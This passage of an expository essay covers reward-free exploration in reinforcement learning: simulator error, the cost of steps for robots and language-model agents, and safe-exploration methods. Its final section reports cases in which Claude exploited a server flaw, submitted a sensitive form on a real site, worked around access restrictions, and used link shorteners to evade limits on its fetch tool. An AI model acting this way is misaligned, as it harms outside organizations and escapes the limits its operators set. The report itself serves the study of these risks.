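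Errors in the simulator put a limit on what any amount of exploration there can achieve. Suppose that, for every action, the simulator assigns at most a share $\eta$ of the probability to the wrong next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error at step $h$ changes the expected reward over the remaining $H-h$ steps by at most $\eta(H-h)$. A policy's simulated and real values can therefore differ by up to

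$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \eta\,(H-h) = \eta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

In the earlier example with 100 states and a horizon of 10, preparing for any reward with an accuracy of 0.1 took 4 billion episodes. If the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability, its values can be off by 0.45, and running more episodes doesn't reduce this error. To keep the error to 0.1, the simulator must misplace no more than about 0.2%. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the errors push in the same direction, but they show that beyond some point, improving the simulator's physics helps more than running more steps.

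An agent that seeks novelty may be especially likely to run into simulator errors, because a novelty reward doesn't distinguish them from real discoveries. If a simulated robot can push its foot through the floor, the result is a state it has never seen, so the reward encourages it to go there. Engineers can vary friction, weight and delays during training so that a policy doesn't depend on one exact setting, but this only addresses errors in the properties they thought to vary.

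### Robots, live services and patients

On physical robots, steps are expensive and have to happen in real time. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data Collection*, collected over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, using between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time. This was a lot for robotics, but a fast simulator can run that many short episodes in seconds. If each attempt counts as an episode, the same fleet would need more than 800 years to collect 4 billion episodes.

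Resetting the robot between episodes adds labor. If the robot in the two rooms explores for a million steps in episodes of 50, somebody has to carry it back to its corner 20,000 times. At ten seconds each, that takes about 56 hours, whether or not the robot sees a reward. The first premise is therefore weak for exploration on a physical robot, unless the person's time goes mainly into providing the reward, as when somebody has to judge individual actions.

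Hou and colleagues give two examples of free exploration, and testing a robot in a laboratory fits the idea better than trying out a website's design on a small share of its users. A bad design does as much harm per visitor in a small trial as in a large one. Limiting the trial to 1% of visitors reduces the total harm only because fewer people see the design. In the inequality, $M$ is small but $c_0$ is not.

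Exploring without observing the reward is almost as harmful to patients as exploring with it, because the wrong drug harms a patient whether or not the algorithm records the outcome. Steier makes a similar point about self-driving vehicles, whose controllers have to work reliably from the start. An agent can still learn about treatment from existing hospital records, since those patients have already received their care, but the records cover only the treatments their doctors chose.

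How much this matters depends on how much the new policy differs from the old one. Steier describes a measure of coverage called the *concentrability coefficient*, which grows as the data contain fewer of the situations that the new policy would produce. Suppose a new policy would give a drug to half of a group of patients, and doctors gave it to one in 200 of them. The ratio of the two rates is 100, and the number of records needed grows with this ratio. If doctors never gave the drug to this group, no number of records is enough without further assumptions. Where coverage is poor, Steier advises estimating the policy's value from the records but not yet using the policy.

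### Computation becomes scarce

When environment steps are free, computation limits how much an agent can train. A computer has to simulate each step, run the agent's network to choose an action, and update the network. As a rule of thumb, training on one example takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter if the network uses each parameter once. For a network with 10 million parameters, training once on each of 250 million steps takes $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or two and a half minutes on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ per second. For a network with 10 billion parameters, the same training takes about 42 hours.

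Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to divide computation between a larger network and more steps. Game scores don't rise smoothly with training, so they convert each score into the least computation with which a network of any size can reach it. They call this *intrinsic performance*, and found that it follows a power law in the size of the network and the number of steps. For a network with $n$ parameters after $E$ steps, what holds the agent back is a sum of two terms,

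$$\left(\frac{n_c}{n}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{E_c}{E}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $n_c$, $E_c$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the environment. The computation is roughly proportional to $nE$, so making only one of them large is wasteful, because the other term then dominates. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, a hundred times the computation should go into a network ten times as large that trains on ten times as many steps. In a toy task built from images of handwritten digits, a longer horizon mostly changed the constant in the relationship between computation and the best network size, and left the exponent nearly the same.

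An agent that explores a slow environment should have a larger network than one with the same computing budget in a fast simulator, because enlarging the network adds proportionally less to the time per step. If the environment takes 10 milliseconds per step and the network takes 1, doubling the network raises the total from 11 milliseconds to 12, which is worthwhile if it saves a tenth of the steps. If the environment takes a thousandth of a millisecond, the same change nearly doubles the time per step.

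An agent that stores its transitions can also train on each of them many times. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) found that, for three algorithms on simulated control tasks, the data and computation needed to reach a given score lie on a predictable curve, and that the number of updates per new step determines the position on that curve. More updates per step mean fewer steps but more computation. However, too many updates on too little data lead to overfitting and can leave a network less able to learn.

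Here is an invented example with a curve of this shape. An agent that makes $\sigma$ updates per step needs $100{,}000 + 400{,}000/\sigma$ steps to reach a certain score. The last two columns give the total cost, measured in updates:

| Updates per step | Steps | Updates | Cost if steps are free | Cost if a step costs 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.7 million | 425,000 | 425,000 | 17.4 million |
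| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 5.5 million |
| 4 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 2.8 million |
| 8 | 150,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| 16 | 125,000 | 2 million | 2 million | 3.3 million |

If a step costs as much as $p$ updates, making $2\sqrt{p}$ updates per step minimizes total cost in this example. So an agent with two phases should make few updates per step while exploration is free, and many once steps have a cost.

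The Atari comparisons gave every agent the same number of rewarded steps but did not equalize computation, and a free pre-training phase of 250 million steps uses a lot of it. An agent without pre-training could use the same computation for more updates, a larger network or more planning. To test whether pre-training is a good use of resources when steps are free, an experiment would have to match the agents' total computation as well as their rewarded steps.

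### Language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model reads a web page or a program's output as text and writes its next action as text. Running the agent costs money even when the website is free, because providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. In 2025, the list price of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a widely used model, was $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

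Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens from a page and 500 from the agent, and the agent rereads the whole session before every action. In a 50-step session, it reads about 3.2 million tokens and writes 25,000, which costs about $10, or 20 cents per step. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for text the model has already processed, the session costs a little under $2. At these prices, a million steps would cost about $30,000 to $200,000, and 250 million steps, the length of the free phase on one Atari game, would cost at least $8 million. A company that runs its own model may pay less, but it pays about the same for an unrewarded step as for a rewarded one, unless checking the result is expensive.

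For such agents, a practical unrewarded phase has to be short and targeted. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried one that starts from expert demonstrations. They explain that ordinary reinforcement learning is difficult for these agents because many websites give no reliable reward. A site may appear to accept a form, for example, without showing whether each field was correct. Most real environments for language-model agents also lack a reliable simulator and a standard way to reset.

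Their method has three steps:

1. Take the states that the experts passed through, such as the pages on the way to booking a flight.
2. In each state, let the model propose several actions that differ from the expert's, carry them out, and record what happens next.
3. Train the model on these records, without any reward.

A model can learn from the results of its own actions in two ways. In *implicit world modeling*, the model learns to predict the next state, such as the error message that follows an invalid date, and then learns to imitate experts. In *self-reflection*, the model compares the results of its own actions with the result of the expert's, explains in writing why the expert's choice was better, and trains on both the explanation and the choice.

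Zhang and colleagues tested both methods in eight environments, including websites, tool use and navigation. Both did better than imitation alone, and they could match or beat it with half the expert data or less. In environments that do provide rewards, reinforcement learning also reached substantially better results when it started from one of these agents. This supports the third premise, that unrewarded experience makes later learning faster. The experiments also used far less interaction than the Atari ones, with at most about ten times as many recorded actions as the experts' own.

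So little exploration was enough largely because of the demonstrations. In a 30-step combination lock, one demonstration passes through all 30 states, and trying the other action once in each state completes the map. Zhang and colleagues describe the demonstrations as anchors that let the agent explore deep into an environment. But the experts were already pursuing tasks, so this isn't exploration before anyone knows what the agent is for. It resembles the maze experiment in which the rats that benefited most had explored up to the place where the food would later be.

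Exploring from the middle of a demonstration takes more steps if the agent can't restore a saved state. To try another action at step 20, it must repeat the first 19 actions. Trying one alternative in each state of a 30-step demonstration this way yields 30 new transitions but takes 465 steps. On a live website, some actions, such as buying the last ticket, can't be repeated at all.

### Why an agent without a task may cause damage

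An agent with a task usually has some reason to avoid breaking itself, since a broken robot collects no further reward. Without a task, it has only its intrinsic reward, which may encourage harmful behavior. Under the entropy method of Hazan and colleagues, a state that takes up half of the agent's time earns a reward of about 0.7, while one that takes up a thousandth earns 6.9. A rare state earns the same high reward whether it is hard to reach or the agent has just been lucky enough to avoid it so far.

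A curiosity-driven agent can learn to stay alive in a video game, but only after dying several times. A robot may not be able to learn to avoid falling down stairs this way, because the first fall could break it.

Guarantees for every possible reward make the problem worse, because the log has to include dangerous actions too. In the example with 100 states, if some policy could take an action in every episode, that action has to appear in Jin and colleagues' log at least once per 8,000 episodes on average. If driving off the top step is one of these actions, the robot would fall down the stairs about 50 million times in the 400 billion episodes their method collects.

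### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as being able to return. Most guarantees for exploration assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, which would make every mistake reversible. These guarantees don't hold for a helicopter, which can't take off again after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that people learning to fly a model helicopter lift it only slightly at first, so that it will land safely if they switch it off at any moment.

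Their definition imagines that somebody may recall the agent at a random time $T$. An exploring policy is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets home from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta$$

where $s_T$ is the state it is in when the recall comes. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. A single return policy has to work well enough across all the environments that the agent considers possible. If the way back is either up or left, and the agent can't tell which, knowing that a way back exists is not enough.

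Safety depends on the agent's whole policy. Moldovan and Abbeel show that a list of forbidden states, though simpler, doesn't capture this, because risk can build up with every action the agent takes in a certain state. Passing through that state once may be acceptable even when staying there is not.

Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. The method therefore uses a stricter test that a computer can run efficiently. It replaces the many possible environments with their average and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain transition. If a move is possible with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for $p = 0.5$, 0.18 for $p = 0.9$ and zero when the agent is certain. The resulting estimate never overstates the chance of getting home, so every policy that passes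 the test is safe, but some safe policies fail it. In one small example, the method estimated the risk of getting trapped at twice its true value.

They tested this on a simulated rover crossing a map of Mars, 2 kilometers by 1, in squares of 20 meters. The rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. It took 15,000 steps at each safety level:

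| Required chance of getting home | Information gained about the terrain | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 |

Requiring a way back more than doubled what the rover learned, because the unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater and could explore no further. A weaker requirement allowed much more exploration, but the owner of a single rover may not want to accept a 30% risk of losing it. The more careful planning also used more computation. At the 98% level, planning 15,000 steps took about a day. Waiting for instructions from Earth for the same steps would take almost six months, with a signal delay of 16.6 minutes per step.

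Moldovan and Abbeel stress that the agent has to learn about some places without visiting them. Their rover started with a satellite map and could measure the height of the ground ahead. Their method would not help a robot that can recognize a staircase only by falling down it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) relies on similar knowledge. Its agent starts from states known to be safe and moves outwards cautiously. The method gives similar guarantees that the agent can return, but needs less computation. It applies to environments in which the outcome of each action is certain.

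Being able to return also doesn't rule out damage along the way. Suppose the robot breaks a vase and drives home. If its state consists only of its position, it is back where it started and the trip was safe by this definition. If the state also includes the condition of the vase, the robot can never return to its original state. The designer therefore has to know in advance what the state should include.

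### Safe exploration for any reward

Another approach is to tell the agent what counts as damage but nothing about its later task. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) give the agent a cost function and a limit $\tau$ on the expected total cost of an episode. They scale rewards and costs so that each totals at most 1 per episode. The agent must, with high probability, stay within the limit in every exploration episode, and must afterwards be able to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward.

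This is impossible for an agent that starts with no information, because it has to act before it knows which actions are costly. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the agent already has a safe policy, such as a set of driving rules, whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin $\kappa$. Their method, SWEET, works as follows:

1. Follow the safe policy and use the data to estimate the transition probabilities.
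2. Compute, for each policy, an upper bound on how far its estimated value could be from the truth.
3. Once the estimates for the safe policy are accurate enough, allow any policy whose estimated cost plus this error bound stays within the limit.
4. Among the allowed policies, follow the one with the largest error bound, update the estimates, and repeat until all the bounds are small.

The agent can even prepare for tasks whose best policies are too risky to follow in every episode of exploration, because it can follow them occasionally. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.1, the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.05, and a risky policy always causes an accident with a cost of 1. An agent that picks the risky policy in 5% of episodes and the safe one in the rest has an expected cost of 0.0975, which is within the limit. The error bound for the risky policy is at most 20 times the bound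 for this mixture, so the agent can make it small by making the mixture's bound small enough.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. For listed states, with safety required only during exploration, the number of episodes is at most about

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Without a constraint it is $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$, which is the earlier bound of $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ after rescaling the rewards. The number of states, the number of actions, the horizon and the accuracy all enter in the same way, which is the sense in which safety adds nearly nothing.

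A safety limit adds a good deal to the bound on episodes if the margins are small. In the example with 100 states, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.05$ raise the bound from 4 billion episodes to 416 billion. If the later task has a different safety limit, also with a margin of 0.1, the bound rises to about 40 trillion. These are upper bounds, and a particular environment may need far fewer episodes.

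The more serious limitation is that the constraint applies to expected cost. If an accident has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.1 allows an accident in up to one episode out of ten. Every episode also begins from the same start state, so damage from an accident doesn't carry over. This setup is reasonable for the power consumption of a mobile phone network but much less so for driving, which are Huang and colleagues' two examples.

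Lowering the limit doesn't solve this. To guarantee fewer than one expected accident in $N$ episodes, the limit must be below $1/N$. Since neither $\Delta$ nor $\kappa$ can be larger than the limit, the number of episodes in the formula then exceeds $HS^2A \times N^4$, far more than $N$. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that the agent finishes exploring before its first expected accident. It covers harms that are tolerable at some known rate, but irreversible harms require a condition closer to Moldovan and Abbeel's.

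Both approaches also require some knowledge of what people want, because somebody has to supply a cost function or a description of home before exploration begins. This may still be much easier than specifying every later task. The owner of the robot in the two rooms may not know yet whether it will deliver parcels or guard the door, but can already say that it shouldn't fall down the stairs.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

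On the live internet, an agent's mistakes may harm people other than its developer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, acted on real systems in ways nobody had intended. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

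*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, even though it judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

The agents in these cases were doing tasks, so the cases are not evidence of what unrewarded exploration would do. They do show that a developer's expense for running a step can leave out most of the work the step creates. Submitting a form takes almost no effort, but someone at the agency may have to read it, and the developer has to find and notify the affected organizations. An agent exploring without a reward would have no task leading it to such a form, but it would also have no reason to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent learning from what happens after it fills in a form incorrectly. That is a good way to learn on a copy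 of a website, but on the real site it could cause the same kind of incident.

Without access to live websites, a developer has to build copies for agents to practise on. Agents can again explore freely, because the copies can be reset and a wrongly submitted form affects nobody. But like a simulated robot, a copy includes only what somebody thought to reproduce, so it can lack some of the real site's pages, restrictions and error messages.
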